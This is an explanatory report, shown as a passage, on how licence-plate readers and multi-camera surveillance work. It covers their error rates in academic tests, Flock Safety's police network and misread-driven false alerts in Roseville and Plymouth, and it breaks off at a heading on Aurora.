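# Licence-plate readers and multi-camera AI surveillance: accuracy, privacy, misuse and regulation

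## How plate readers and analytic cameras work

An automatic licence-plate reader is a camera with software that converts a vehicle's licence plate into text. Americans call it ALPR, and the British call it ANPR, for automatic number-plate recognition. Police use plate readers to find stolen cars, look for wanted or missing people and work out where a vehicle has been. Toll operators, car parks and traffic planners use similar equipment to charge drivers or study journeys. Plate readers belong to a wider class of analytic cameras, which use software to interpret images that, with older CCTV, a person had to interpret at a screen. Such software can recognise a vehicle by its appearance, follow it from camera to camera, or count the people in a street.

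The British Home Office's Police Scientific Development Branch invented the licence-plate reader in 1976 and had working prototypes by 1979, according to Geoffrey Hill, an engineer on early commercial projects, writing in Traffic Technology Today in 2026. Its original purpose is less clear. A Canadian university report, *Automated License Plate Recognition*, says the aim was to stop IRA car bombs, while Payne (1981), in *The Automatic Number Plate Reading System*, described a device for detecting the drivers of stolen cars. Payne was writing at the time, in a police research journal, so this was at least the official purpose. The developers tried the device near the Dartford Tunnel in 1982 and then on a bridge over the M1 motorway, where a prototype took 15 seconds to check one car. The M1 trial ended in 1985 because officials thought wider use too expensive, according to texts from the period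 in *What's Wrong with ANPR?* (2013), a report by the campaign group No CCTV. Cheaper computers made wider use more affordable in the 1990s. Britain approved average-speed cameras in 1999, and London introduced its congestion charge in 2003. In the United States, the Border Patrol was the first to use plate readers, in the late 1990s, and police departments followed in the 2000s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024). The newest systems, such as those of the American company Flock Safety, founded in 2017, send their records over the mobile-phone network to the supplier's servers, where police forces can search one another's data.

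### From image to alert

The *License Plate Reader Program Best Practices Guide* (2025), from AAMVA, the association of North American vehicle-registration agencies, describes two ways to detect a passing car. Either a sensor, such as a wire loop in the road or an infrared beam, registers the car, or software finds a likely plate in the video, checking up to 60 images a second. The camera then takes one still picture at the best distance, or several in quick succession with different flash and shutter settings.

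At night, plate readers use infrared images. A lamp shines infrared light on the plate, and the background reflects it while the characters do not, though on some plates this is reversed. A filter on the lens blocks headlights. The resulting image has strong contrast but no colour, so many installations add a second camera for the whole vehicle. Colour helps distinguish one state's plates from another's, but a colour camera is nearly useless in the dark without extra white light. Monochrome cameras tend to give the sharpest image and cost less.

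Next, the software has to find the plate in the picture. AAMVA counts this among the hardest steps, since bumper stickers and other lettering can resemble a plate. The software then separates the characters from the background and converts each into a letter or digit, a process called optical character recognition (OCR). It can confuse B with 8 or G with 6. Character designs vary by state, frames cover the edges of plates, and temporary plates often lack reflective coating, so cameras can read them only in daylight.

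AAMVA lists a further, optional step in which the system uses the plate's logo, background graphics and lettering to identify the state or province that issued it. This step matters in the United States because two states can issue the same combination of characters. A system that ignores the state can read an innocent driver's plate correctly and still match it to a stolen plate from another state.

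A read is the record a camera makes of one passing vehicle. It contains the plate number, an image of the plate, a wider image of the vehicle, the date and time, and the camera's location and identification number, according to *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (2026), an inquiry by the San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury, a panel of Californian residents who examine local government. A misread is a read whose text or issuing state differs from the real plate. Lieberman (2026) of Flock stresses in *How an Automatic License Plate Recognition System Works* that a read contains no name, address or date of birth, and that Flock's plate readers do not use face recognition. This is a fair description of the record, but police can look up a vehicle's registered owner from its plate.

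Within moments, the system compares the plate it has read with one or more hot lists, which are lists of plates that police want to be alerted to. In the United States, the main source is the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that covers stolen plates, stolen vehicles and vehicles linked to wanted or missing people. According to the Congressional Research Service, it is updated twice a day, so a recovered car may stay on a local copy of the list for some hours, or longer if nobody cancels the entry. Local police can also add plates.

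If the read matches, the system sends an alert to a dispatcher or to officers nearby. Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy* also counts a match on a vehicle's characteristics as an alert, which is a looser test than a plate match. Neither kind of alert is conclusive. American officers may not arrest on the match alone and must first confirm that the information is accurate and current. Lieberman calls an alert a lead that needs human review.

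Most cars match nothing, but the system stores their reads anyway. Flock keeps reads for 30 days by default, and each customer can choose a different retention period.

### What the error figures measure

The recognition rate is the share of plates on which the software reads every character correctly. One wrong character makes the whole read wrong, so this rate is lower than the share of individual characters read correctly, and the two are easy to confuse. Lieberman reports that Flock's system achieves over 98% for plate capture, over 96% for OCR accuracy and over 97% for the issuing state, but doesn't define these terms. If the 96% refers to characters, far fewer than 96% of plates are read correctly.

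Alert precision is the share of alerts in which the plate on the road really is the one on the hot list. An officer about to stop a car needs this figure, but cannot get it from the recognition rate alone, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of passing vehicles that are on a hot list. That share is tiny, so even a rare error, repeated over a very large number of ordinary cars, can produce as many false alerts as there are true ones. A misread causes a false alert only if the wrong text happens to match a listed plate, so a longer hot list creates more chances for a false match.

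Precision in this sense also does not measure errors in the list. If the software reads a plate correctly but the list still shows the car as stolen a week after its return, the alert counts as precise, even though it leads the police to stop the owner.

### Alerts, searches and counts

A live alert sends armed officers towards a particular car within minutes, so its typical error is a wrongful stop. The cause may be a misread plate, a missing state or an outdated hot list. In each case, officers can prevent the error by comparing the photograph with the hot-list entry, and the entry with current records, before acting. If the software fails to read a stolen car's plate, the car drives on undetected. Officers can also abuse custom hot lists, for example by adding a former partner's plate to receive a message whenever that person drives past a camera.

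A user can enter all or part of a plate and get the matching stored reads, with their times and places. In an appearance search, the user instead describes the vehicle, such as a dark SUV with a roof rack seen during a certain hour. Deciding from such details that two cameras have photographed the same vehicle is called re-identification, and it is less certain than reading a plate. The San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury points out that the cameras take snapshots rather than following anyone continuously, and that investigators infer the route between them. A misread plate can place a car on a street it never entered, and similar cars can be mistaken for each other. Even a correct read places the car at the scene without showing who drove it. A wrong search result can stay in a case file for a long time because nobody is beside the vehicle to notice the error.

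Abuse is also easier here than with alerts, because the database holds the movements of everyone who drove past and not only of people under suspicion. The main safeguard is the audit log, a record of who searched for what, when and for what stated reason. It is only as good as what users type into it. The grand jury found entries that read simply "Investigation", and noted that the logs do not show whether an officer passed the results on to someone else. (American courts have their own constitutional meaning of "search", which is a separate matter.)

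Counting traffic is much less demanding than identifying individual vehicles. Hill describes an early survey on the M25 motorway around London, in which engineers set up about 50 cameras on bridges, one for each lane, and filmed for three hours of the morning peak. Software read the plates from the tapes and matched entries to exits, and the engineers scaled up the result to allow for unread plates. In trials before the survey, the software had read between 70% and 90% of plates correctly, which is accurate enough for planning a motorway but far too unreliable to justify stopping anyone. Errors matter in a count mainly when they are uneven, for instance if the cameras miss dirty lorries more often than clean cars. Counting people requires only software that detects human figures in the image.

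Data collected to count traffic can be kept and used for other purposes after the count ends. Totals reveal nothing about a single driver, but a survey that keeps plates and times creates a searchable record of movements, even if nobody intended one. People recognised this risk early. When *New Scientist* discovered the M1 trial in 1984, a spokeswoman said there was no present intention of looking for anything except stolen cars, but added that this was flexible, according to extracts reprinted by No CCTV.

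### Poles, patrol cars and shared platforms

Fixed readers sit on poles, bridges and traffic lights and record passing vehicles. Smaller towns often place them on every road in and out to record every car that visits. Readers on patrol cars travel to the vehicles instead. Usually, a processor in the boot reads the plates, checks them against the lists and shows any alert on the officer's screen. *Automated License Plate Readers*, a guide from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), describes patrol cars that collect hundreds of plates from a car park in minutes, and others that drive every block of a neighbourhood in turn. The location of a parked car reveals more about its owner than that of a passing one, since a parked car tends to be outside a home, a clinic or a place of worship.

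Trailer-mounted readers stay at a site for a few days or weeks and work like fixed readers. Handheld readers are mostly phones and tablets, and AAMVA considers them suitable only for speeds below about 45 miles an hour.

Plate reading no longer requires a purpose-built camera. A 2024 Congressional Research Service report cites 2020 estimates that a new plate reader costs $15,000 to $20,000, while plate-reading software for an existing security camera costs as little as $50. Flock sells such software for other makers' cameras and also sells its own video cameras. The police department in Addison, Texas, has 65 plate readers and 20 video cameras from Flock, according to its *Flock Safety FAQs*. When the feeds are on one platform, an officer can start with a plate and then view video from the same area. Some agencies in San Mateo County also send their plate reads to separate systems that combine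 them with other surveillance data.

The platform also controls who else can search the data. On Flock's platform, each police agency groups its cameras into networks and decides which other agencies may search them, approving requests individually or automatically. Once an agency is approved, its officers need no further permission to search. If one agency shares its data with a second, and the second shares with a third, the third still cannot search the first agency's data. Shops and homeowners' associations can share their cameras' plate reads with local police but cannot search police data in return.

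In *We're privacy hawks. Here's why we're alarmed by license plate readers*, an article for the civil-liberties group ACLU of Massachusetts, Sheridan (2026) distinguishes plate readers from traffic-enforcement cameras by which vehicles they record. A plate reader, which drivers may mistake for a speed camera, stores a record of every car that passes. Under the traffic-camera bills before the Massachusetts legislature, an enforcement camera could photograph only a vehicle committing an offence, and the authorities would have to delete the evidence within 48 hours of the case's final outcome. The distinction is weaker for average-speed cameras, which must read every plate at two points to time the journey between them. They differ from police surveillance only in how soon the operator deletes the plates of drivers who kept to the limit.

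### The suppliers and the size of their networks

The San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury calls Flock Safety the largest provider of plate readers in the United States and notes that Vigilant Solutions, now owned by the radio maker Motorola Solutions, was the most common as recently as 2019. Vigilant also collects plate reads with its own vehicle-mounted cameras and sells the data to police and others, according to EFF. Axon, best known for Tasers and body-worn cameras, offers plate reading in patrol cars.

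Nobody publishes an official count of cameras. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use* (2026) cites a crowdsourced map that showed over 137,000 plate readers in the United States at the end of August 2026, more than 80% of them Flock's. *What We Know* (Seets, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, gives a consistent figure of more than 100,000 Flock cameras. The map probably undercounts Motorola's and Axon's mobile readers, because volunteers can map cameras on poles more easily than cameras on patrol cars. Flock reports a presence in more than 6,000 communities and over 20 billion vehicle scans a month.

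San Mateo County, south of San Francisco, had more than 580 cameras in March 2026, including 53 in the small town of Atherton. In a 2020 federal survey, every police department serving over a million residents had plate readers, compared with nearly 22% of all departments, though the figure for all departments is surely out of date.

Growth has since slowed. Several places near San Mateo, including Santa Cruz and Mountain View, have given up their plate readers, and in October 2026 the council of Lincoln Park, a Detroit suburb, had its Flock cameras covered with black plastic bags while it considered what to do. On December 2, Primack reported in *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (2026) that the cuts could affect more than 350 people, after earlier cuts in October. ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) put the number at nearly 400 and attributed the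 cuts to slower growth than the company had expected. In *An Important Update on Our Team*, Flock Safety's leaders said they would concentrate on drones, "responsible LPR" and community safety.

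## Reading accuracy in a test of sixteen models

Flock publishes accuracy figures without saying exactly what it measured, so the best public evidence on misreads comes from university tests. In *Advancing Multinational License Plate Recognition Through Synthetic and Real Data Fusion*, Laroca, Estevam and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the most extensive test in the field. They trained 16 character-reading models and tested them on 12 public datasets of photographs labelled with the correct plate text. Most of the photographs come from Brazil, mainland China and Taiwan, with smaller sets from Europe and the United States.

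### Finding, straightening and reading a plate

In the first stage, the researchers used YOLOv4-CSP, a general-purpose object detector, to draw a rectangle around each likely plate in the photograph. They scored each rectangle by dividing the area it shares with the correct rectangle by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match scores 1. They accepted scores above 0.7, because a rectangle that good usually contains all the characters. The detector found 99.5% of the plates, and 97.4% of its rectangles marked a labelled plate. Some of the rest marked real but unlabelled plates on cars in the background. Detection therefore causes few of the errors on photographs like these.

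A plate seen from the roadside or from a high pole looks like a lopsided quadrilateral. A second network, CDCC-NET, therefore locates the plate's four corners. On average it missed a corner by about 1.5% of the diagonal of the box around the plate. The software then applies a perspective transformation that moves the four corners to those of an upright rectangle, so the plate looks as if it were photographed from straight ahead. Straightening raised the average recognition rate of the 16 models from 94.9% to 96.4%.

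The last stage turns the straightened image into text. Ten of the models came from research on reading text in everyday scenes, five from plate reading and one, Fast-OCR, from reading meters. Some have a separate output for each position on the plate, while Fast-OCR detects each character as a separate object. The researchers scored whole plates rather than individual characters, and they did not use rules about national plate formats to correct the models' output. Nobody on the team knew Chinese well enough to label the Chinese character on each mainland plate, so a model only had to detect that there was one.

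### Familiar and unfamiliar photographs

The researchers split eight of the datasets into training and test photographs. They trained fourteen of the models on all eight datasets together. For CR-NET and Fast-OCR, they left out the largest dataset, from a Brazilian toll road, because these two models need training images with every character's position marked. The models' average accuracy on the test photographs ranged from 94.6% to 97.9%, with STAR-Net and TRBA tied for the highest.

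The researchers used the other four datasets only for testing. Testing on them is closer to real use, because operators install new cameras more often than they retrain the software. Photographs from the same dataset also share quirks of camera, angle and compression. In earlier work, some of the same researchers found that a small program could often tell which dataset a plate image came from. Such quirks can help a model read more photographs from a dataset it was trained on, but not photographs from a new site.

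| Unseen dataset | Plates | Best model (TRBA) | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenALPR-EU (Europe) | 108 | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| PKU (mainland China) | 2,253 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| CLPD (mainland China) | 1,200 | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| CD-HARD (various countries) | 104 | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Average of the four datasets | | 92.9% | 87.7% |

Nearly all of TRBA's fall from 97.9% to 92.9% on new cameras comes from one dataset, CD-HARD. The averages give each dataset equal weight, so 104 difficult plates count as much as 2,253 easy ones. When the plates in each group are pooled, TRBA read about 97.1% correctly in the familiar datasets and 97.7% in the unfamiliar ones. Laroca and colleagues attribute the poor results on CD-HARD mainly to plate designs that were missing from the training data, such as those of Dubai and New South Wales. Many of its plates also sit at steep angles. A reader can therefore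 be very accurate overall at a new site but fail badly on foreign plates there.

The models also ranked differently on the unfamiliar datasets. CNNG, which has a separate output for each position, fell from 96.9% to 86.4%. Fast-OCR, which was trained without one of the datasets, had the lowest average on the eight familiar ones, at 94.6%, but came fourth on the unfamiliar ones, with 90.2%. The researchers attribute this to models like CNNG learning the sequences typical of their training plates, which makes them less accurate when the format changes. There was also a trade-off between accuracy and speed. TRBA was the slowest of the 16, reading 59 plates a second on a powerful graphics processor, against 479 for CNNG.

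The test has a large gap for American policing. Its two American test sets date from 1999 and 2005 and contain only 106 plates between them. The scoring also ignores the issuing state.

### What artificial training images added

The team had only about 15,000 real plate images for training, so they added 700,000 artificial ones. They made 100,000 by printing random characters on blank templates and 300,000 by rearranging the characters of real plates. For the remaining 300,000 they used pix2pix, a generative network that turns a coloured diagram of a plate into a realistic image. It sometimes drew characters that were half 0 and half 8, so the team ran an existing plate reader over the output and kept the images it read with the highest confidence. They concede that this filtering may also have removed some of the more varied images.

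Adding the artificial images to the training data raised the average recognition rate on the familiar datasets from 88.1% to 96.4%. TRBA also improved on the unseen CLPD photographs, from 90.1% to 96.2%. The gain was far larger when real images were scarce. When trained on a tenth of the real images, TRBA read 0.9% of plates without artificial data and 94.5% with it. Real photographs were still necessary, since models trained on templates alone averaged below 50%.

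Artificial training images help most where photographs are hard to obtain. Shpir, Shvai and Nakib (2025), in *License Plate Images Generation with Diffusion Models*, blame European privacy law for keeping the continent's public plate datasets small. Several hold only a few hundred images. The researchers trained an image generator on a private collection of Ukrainian plates. Of 1,000 plates it produced, 136 were unreadable or broke the national format, but adding artificial plates to the recognition training data improved accuracy by 3%.

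### Two commercial systems

Laroca and colleagues also tested two commercial products, Sighthound and OpenALPR. On the eight familiar datasets, Sighthound averaged 83.7% and OpenALPR 92.6%, compared with 97.9% for TRBA. This comparison favours TRBA, which had trained on other photographs from the same collections. On PKU and CLPD, which allow a fairer comparison, TRBA still did better than both products. It read 99.4% of the plates in PKU and 96.2% in CLPD, compared with 89.3% and 85.2% for Sighthound and 96.0% and 91.8% for OpenALPR.

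OpenALPR and Sighthound had their worst results on plates from the Brazilian toll road, reading 69.3% and 57.0% of them correctly. OpenALPR read 95.6% of the car plates but only 43.0% of the motorcycle plates, which are smaller and have two rows of characters. It also read fewer than half of the plates in the Mercosur design, which Brazil had adopted only a few years earlier. On the small American sets, OpenALPR made just one more error than TRBA in 106 plates.

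These were the 2023 versions of both products, and the version of the study published in 2025 reached the journal in August 2024. The figures may well understate the accuracy of what the two companies sell now. The team did not test Flock's or Motorola's readers, so the figures are not direct evidence of how accurate those are.

### How character errors add up

If a model reads each character correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it reads a plate of *n* characters correctly with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per character, it reads a seven-character plate correctly with probability 0.99⁷, or about 93%. If Flock's 96% refers to characters, the same calculation gives an accuracy of only about 75% for seven-character plates.

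Real errors are not independent. *LPLC* (Wojcik, Lima and colleagues, 2025) sorted plates from Brazilian traffic cameras by legibility and measured both rates. Brazilian plates have seven characters, so the results for PARSeq-tiny, the better of two models, are easy to compare with the formula.

| Legibility | Characters correct | Plates correct if errors were independent | Plates actually correct |
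|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 99.5% | 96.7% | 98.1% |
| Good | 98.4% | 89.3% | 92.3% |
| Poor | 93.8% | 63.8% | 72.3% |

The formula underestimates plate accuracy in every row because errors cluster. A badly blurred plate may lose three characters at once, and those three errors spoil one plate instead of three. Small differences in character accuracy still have a large effect on plate accuracy. *Toward Unified Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification and Automatic License Plate Recognition* (Lima, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on images from Brazilian police cameras. One model read 98.7% of characters and 93.8% of plates correctly, and the other read 99.7% and 98.0%. The second model misread about two-thirds fewer plates, although its character accuracy was only one percentage point higher.

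*An Embedded Real-Time License Plate Recognition System for Complex Traffic Scenes* (2026) found that errors on partly hidden plates typically involved a single character. Such errors are a problem for police because a plate number with one wrong character still looks valid and may belong to somebody else.

### Causes of misreads

Characters of similar shape are the most familiar cause of misreadings. *Efficient License Plate Recognition via Pseudo-Labeled Supervision with Grounding DINO and YOLOv8* (2025) counted which characters a model mistook for which, and the common pairs were O and 0, and B and 8. On a set of Brazilian plates, they also included I and 1, J and U, and D and O. Where plates follow a fixed format, software can settle some of these cases. A Brazilian plate begins with three letters, so an apparent 8 in second place must be a misread letter, probably a B. The format does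 not help distinguish J from U, or H from M, another confusion that Lima and colleagues observed. American personalised plates have no fixed format, so software cannot check them this way.

*TransLPRNet* (2025) explains that blur, uneven light and distortion remove the small details that distinguish similar characters. Glare can do the same. In one example from *LPTR-AFLNet* (2025), white characters merged with a background that had turned whitish, and the model read a J as a 0. That model also struggled with yellow plates because most of its training images showed blue ones. Straightening the image corrects much of the tilt but cannot restore a stroke that dirt or wear has removed.

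Night images are a large source of misreads. In the police-camera data of Lima and colleagues, infrared images made up 21.5% of the total but 46.2% of the better model's misreads, so an infrared image was about three times as likely to be misread as a non-infrared one. Headlights overexposed some of the infrared images, and others had too little contrast. Lima and colleagues suggest catching misreads by comparing the recognised make and colour with the vehicle's official record, though infrared images contain no colour.

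### Plates that are barely legible

These results all depend on which photographs the researchers chose. Laroca and colleagues left out a popular Chinese dataset partly because compression had made many of its plates hard to read. Lima and colleagues discarded images with extreme damage or obstruction, so their 98.0% applies to plates that a person could read.

*LPLCv2* (Wojcik, Machoski and colleagues, 2026) documents many worse images from traffic cameras. The researchers graded 41,487 plates that they collected over three days from more than 700 cameras in the Brazilian state of Paraná. About 44% were perfect, 25% good, 18% poor (distorted but still identifiable) and 13% illegible except where a camera's zoom view revealed the text. A tenth of the images came from faulty cameras that turned the whole picture magenta. The researchers had removed partly hidden plates, so a camera's raw output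 could be worse.

Accuracy figures usually exclude illegible plates because nobody knows their correct text. In the first version of this dataset, PARSeq-tiny read 91.4% of the plates with known text, or about 80% of all plates if the illegible ones count as failures. A missed read need not harm anyone if the system discards the image instead of guessing. *LPLCv2* trains a classifier to separate usable plates from unusable ones before reading them. The classifier scored about 97% on F1, a measure that penalises both wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted plates.

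Distance is another source of bad images. In the *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* (Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026), teams received five consecutive images of each plate, taken while the vehicle was still far from the camera. In the final, 99 teams tried to read 3,000 plates. The winner got 82.13% right and the average team 61.3%. The best entries differed widely in design, but most made good use of all five images. The third-placed team, for example, ran four models on every image and chose each character by a vote among the 20 answers.

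Some teams first tried to sharpen the plates with super-resolution, which uses a neural network to fill in missing detail. The winner trained its sharpening and reading models together, on matched distant and close images from the competition. Ready-made sharpening models are riskier. When Wojcik and colleagues applied three of them to the *LPLC* plates, the best one improved the reading of 647 plates and worsened the reading of 1,945. Another added characters that were not in the original image, and an investigator who saw only the sharpened picture would have no way to notice them as additions.

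The competition also compared each system's average confidence on correct and wrong reads. The third-placed team's system read 80.17% of plates correctly, but its average confidence was only 2.38 percentage points higher on correct reads than on wrong ones. The sixth-placed team's system read 79.50% correctly, with a gap of 20.47 points. The sixth-placed system would probably be more useful to police, because its confidence scores would help officers judge which reads to doubt.

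A system can also leave uncertain characters blank. *HAT Super-Resolution and a PARSeq+CLIP4STR Voting Ensemble* (Sivarama Krishnan and Sivarama Krishnan, 2026) describes a system that did this in another contest, which awarded two points for a correct character, deducted one for a wrong character and gave none for a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns 2*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds one-third, so the system left a character blank when its confidence was below 0.33. Police use would call for a much higher threshold. If a wrong character did nine times as much harm as a correct one did good, the system should answer only when it was at least 90% sure.

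### Vision-language models as plate readers

Vision-language models, the general-purpose AI models that answer questions about images, can read a plate without separate detection and recognition stages. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models as a Zero-Shot Learning Alternative* (Tijjani, Mustapaha and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 88 difficult photographs from Nigeria. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 37 perfect answers, and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision did worst, with 13. The test was severe because 28 photographs showed several plates and the model had to read them all. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones. Llama often replied that it could not extract the text. The researchers scored this as a failure, but in police use it would be much safer than a guess.

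Training on plates makes a large difference to accuracy. *LP-LLM* (Gong and Liu, 2026) tested models on 2,000 severely blurred images from traffic cameras and dashcams. Two conventional readers got fewer than half the plates right, while an unmodified vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, got 62.1% right. Fine-tuning on plates raised this to 81.5%, and adding a component that gathers visual evidence separately for each character position raised it to 89.4%. The component is meant to counter a weakness of general models, which do not account for a plate's fixed length and character order and can produce a fluent but wrong string.

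*BLPR* (2026) proposes a more cautious arrangement, in which a conventional reader handles most plates and a vision-language model is used only when the reader's confidence is low. This gives the vision-language model fewer chances to invent a plate, but it depends on the first reader having low confidence when it is wrong. Wojcik and colleagues found that readers often give wrong answers with high confidence, particularly when all but one or two characters are clear, and those misreads would never reach the second model.

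## Roseville and Aurora: wrong alerts, checked and unchecked

A person who looks at the photograph can still catch a misread that the software rated with full confidence. Police in Roseville, a Californian city near Sacramento, check every alert from their Flock cameras this way. Of 1,427 alerts about stolen vehicles or vehicles linked to felonies, 1,011 (71%) were misreads and 416 were correct matches, according to the Roseville Police Department. None of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest. The alerts, about two a day, date from 2023 and 2024, according to Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026), which cites police records that Business Insider obtained.

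### Six steps before a stop

The department's rule is that an alert alone never justifies a stop. Its published procedure runs as follows:

1. A dispatcher compares the photograph of the plate with the plate on the hot list.
2. The dispatcher asks the agency that listed the plate whether it still wants the vehicle.
3. If the plate appears to match, officers search the area where the camera recorded it.
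4. An officer who finds the vehicle checks that its physical plate matches the hot-list entry.
5. The officer confirms the plate number aloud with the dispatcher.
6. The department confirms that an active criminal violation is still associated with the vehicle, and only then may officers stop it.

The dispatcher makes the first comparison at a desk, with no car to follow, and should catch most misreads. The call to the listing agency removes outdated entries, the main fault auditors found in Los Angeles. Checking two alerts a day adds little work, but a department with fifty times as many would need staff for it.

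None of the six steps mentions the issuing state or the vehicle type. But the department adds that officers will not stop a vehicle that is "not a match", so a careful dispatcher would presumably check those too.

### Misreads, missed cars and Flock's explanation

The errors in Roseville were the kind that laboratory tests would predict. The software read a 9 as an 8, a 3 as a 2 and a 1 as a 4, according to *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, an analysis by Red Banyan, a public-relations firm that advises technology companies. It misread one driver's plate at least six times, always reading the 9 as an 8, and a police supervisor joked about having memorised the number, according to TechSpot. The 1,011 misreads therefore involved fewer than 1,011 drivers. A commuter whose plate is one character away from a stolen one can set off the same false alert repeatedly. When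 a photograph showed only part of a plate, the software apparently guessed the rest instead of discarding the read, according to Techdirt.

Flock blamed what it called a "particularly unique deployment". Roseville wanted pictures of only the backs of vehicles, to avoid recording faces, and its older cameras stood higher and farther from traffic than Flock recommends. Height and distance make plates harder to read. The rear view is a weaker excuse, since many American states issue no front plate. Flock is also responsible for installing and maintaining its equipment, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*, so it could have moved or replaced the cameras.

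Flock also said the cameras' performance had improved significantly, which the police dispute. In April 2025 a supervisor told the company that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong, according to Red Banyan. That week came after the two years in the count and had a higher error rate than their average, though one week is a small sample.

The cameras also missed wanted cars. Techdirt reports that in at least two cases, a suspect's vehicle passed through the network without the cameras capturing a usable picture of its plate. A Flock product manager told the department by email that the company was working on software to detect missed cars automatically, so that it would not have to rely on customers to notice them. Nobody knows how many wanted cars the cameras missed, because there is no record of a plate that the system failed to read.

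The police department stresses that the 71% applies only to alerts, not searches. The count did cover only alerts, but searches rely on the same plate reads. If a camera misreads a plate, an officer who searches for the real number will not find that sighting.

Roseville has kept the system. According to Carscoops, the city says the cameras have helped solve crimes that might otherwise have gone unsolved. When the city had ten cameras, CBS News reported that police had counted 101 enforcement incidents in a year, 66 of which ended in arrests. Alerts can therefore lead to arrests, but we can't tell from these figures how many of those arrests police would have made anyway. Some residents still object, and a group called Deflock Roseville held a public forum in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Roseville residents raise privacy concerns over Flock license plate reader cameras*.

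### Why a good reader can send mostly wrong alerts

A 71% error rate among alerts does not mean that the cameras misread 71% of plates. Let *h* be the base rate, the share of passing cars that are on a hot list. Let *r* be the recognition rate, and let *m* be the chance that the system mistakes an unwanted car for a wanted one. Out of every car that passes, a share *hr* is wanted and produces a true alert. The unwanted cars make up a share 1 − *h*, and a fraction *m* of them produce false alerts. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the alert precision:

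precision = *hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *h*)*m*)

Suppose one car in 10,000 is wanted, and the software reads 93% of plates correctly and mistakes one in every 4,400 other cars for a wanted one. Of a million passing cars, 100 are wanted, and 93 of these produce true alerts. The other 999,900 produce about 227 false alerts. So 93 of the 320 alerts are true, a precision of about 29%, the same as in Roseville.

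The values of *h* and *m* in this example are assumptions chosen to reproduce Roseville's result. Changing one at a time shows which affects the result more.

| Assumption changed | True alerts per million cars | False alerts per million cars | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 227 | 29% |
| Every wanted car read correctly | 100 | 227 | 31% |
| Half as many false matches (*m* = 1 in 8,800) | 93 | 114 | 45% |
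| Ten times as many wanted cars (*h* = 1 in 1,000) | 930 | 227 | 80% |

Reading every wanted car correctly barely improves precision, which depends far more on how often other cars match the list by mistake. To reach 90% precision with the original base rate, the system could wrongly flag only about one in 97,000 of those other cars. The table also shows that the same camera could perform well on a road with many stolen cars and badly in a quiet suburb.

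Roseville's count gives only the ratio of false alerts to true ones, about 2.4 to 1. Many combinations of *h* and *m* produce that ratio. Red Banyan calculates that 71% of alerts would be wrong if one car in every thousand were wanted and one in every 400 reads of other cars produced a false match. Real base rates are certainly low. Red Banyan cites figures from a Maryland police intelligence centre, where about 0.2% of reads matched any list, and most of those matches concerned registration or emissions rather than serious crime.

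Flock cannot control the base rate, but it can partly control the rate of false matches. If 7% of reads are wrong, the assumed value of *m* means that about one misread in 308 matches a listed plate. Better cameras would produce fewer misreads. The software could also withhold an alert when the make or colour it recognises contradicts the hot-list entry, although it would then miss some stolen cars whose make or colour it got wrong.

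### Flock's accuracy claims and partial matches

According to Business Insider, the 96% accuracy figure on Flock's website is for reading characters in optimal conditions. Flock has also said that its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates that pass them. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) cites this second figure, which Red Banyan traces to a court case. The institute, a law firm, represents residents suing San Jose and Norfolk over their plate readers.

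The two figures are hard to reconcile. On a seven-character plate, 96% character accuracy means an average of 0.28 wrong characters per plate. If only 7% of plates contain any error, those plates must average four wrong characters each. That could happen if nearly all misreads came from badly blurred pictures, but the errors Roseville described typically involved a single character. Perhaps Flock measured the two figures under different conditions.

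Independent tests could settle the question, but Flock has made them difficult. In 2021 the research firm IPVM found that Flock's readers misidentified the issuing state in about one in ten reads. Flock then blocked IPVM from buying its cameras for testing, according to Techdirt.

At 93% accuracy, Flock's 20 billion reads a month would include about 1.4 billion errors. Hughes (2026), in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras*, calculates 200 million errors using 99%, an accuracy figure Flock has also claimed. The 1.4 billion figure probably overstates the number of misreads, because the 7% of plates that Flock does not capture accurately may include some it does not record at all. Nearly all misreads match nothing on a hot list, so they don't produce alerts for officers.

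Some false alerts occur even when the software reads the plate correctly. In June 2026 police in Plymouth, Minnesota, detained a motoring journalist and his wife in a shop's car park. He was test-driving a Range Rover with the plate 34 10 DTM, and the hot list contained 34 DTM. The 10 was in smaller characters, but the system would have sent the alert even if it had been full size, according to an explanation quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026). Police had asked for alerts on partial matches because a witness may remember only part of a plate. Officers are supposed to notice the extra characters.

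A partial match of this kind greatly increases the chance of stopping the wrong car. If any two digits can fill the gap, a single entry for 34 DTM matches a hundred plates. Officers sometimes create the same problem by hand when they enter several variations of one plate to allow for misreads. A partial match is reasonable when the police have only part of a number, but mistakes are more likely if the alert looks the same as one for a full match.

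The Plymouth police had tracked the Range Rover for days before the stop, according to the Institute for Justice. Hoggard (2026), in *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*, attributes the stop to a camera error. Plymouth officers told the couple that police in nearby Minneapolis would have "come at you with guns drawn", according to Kalmowitz (2026), in *A Flock Camera Error Ended With An Auto Journalist Detained By Police*.

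### Aurora: the right number from the wrong state

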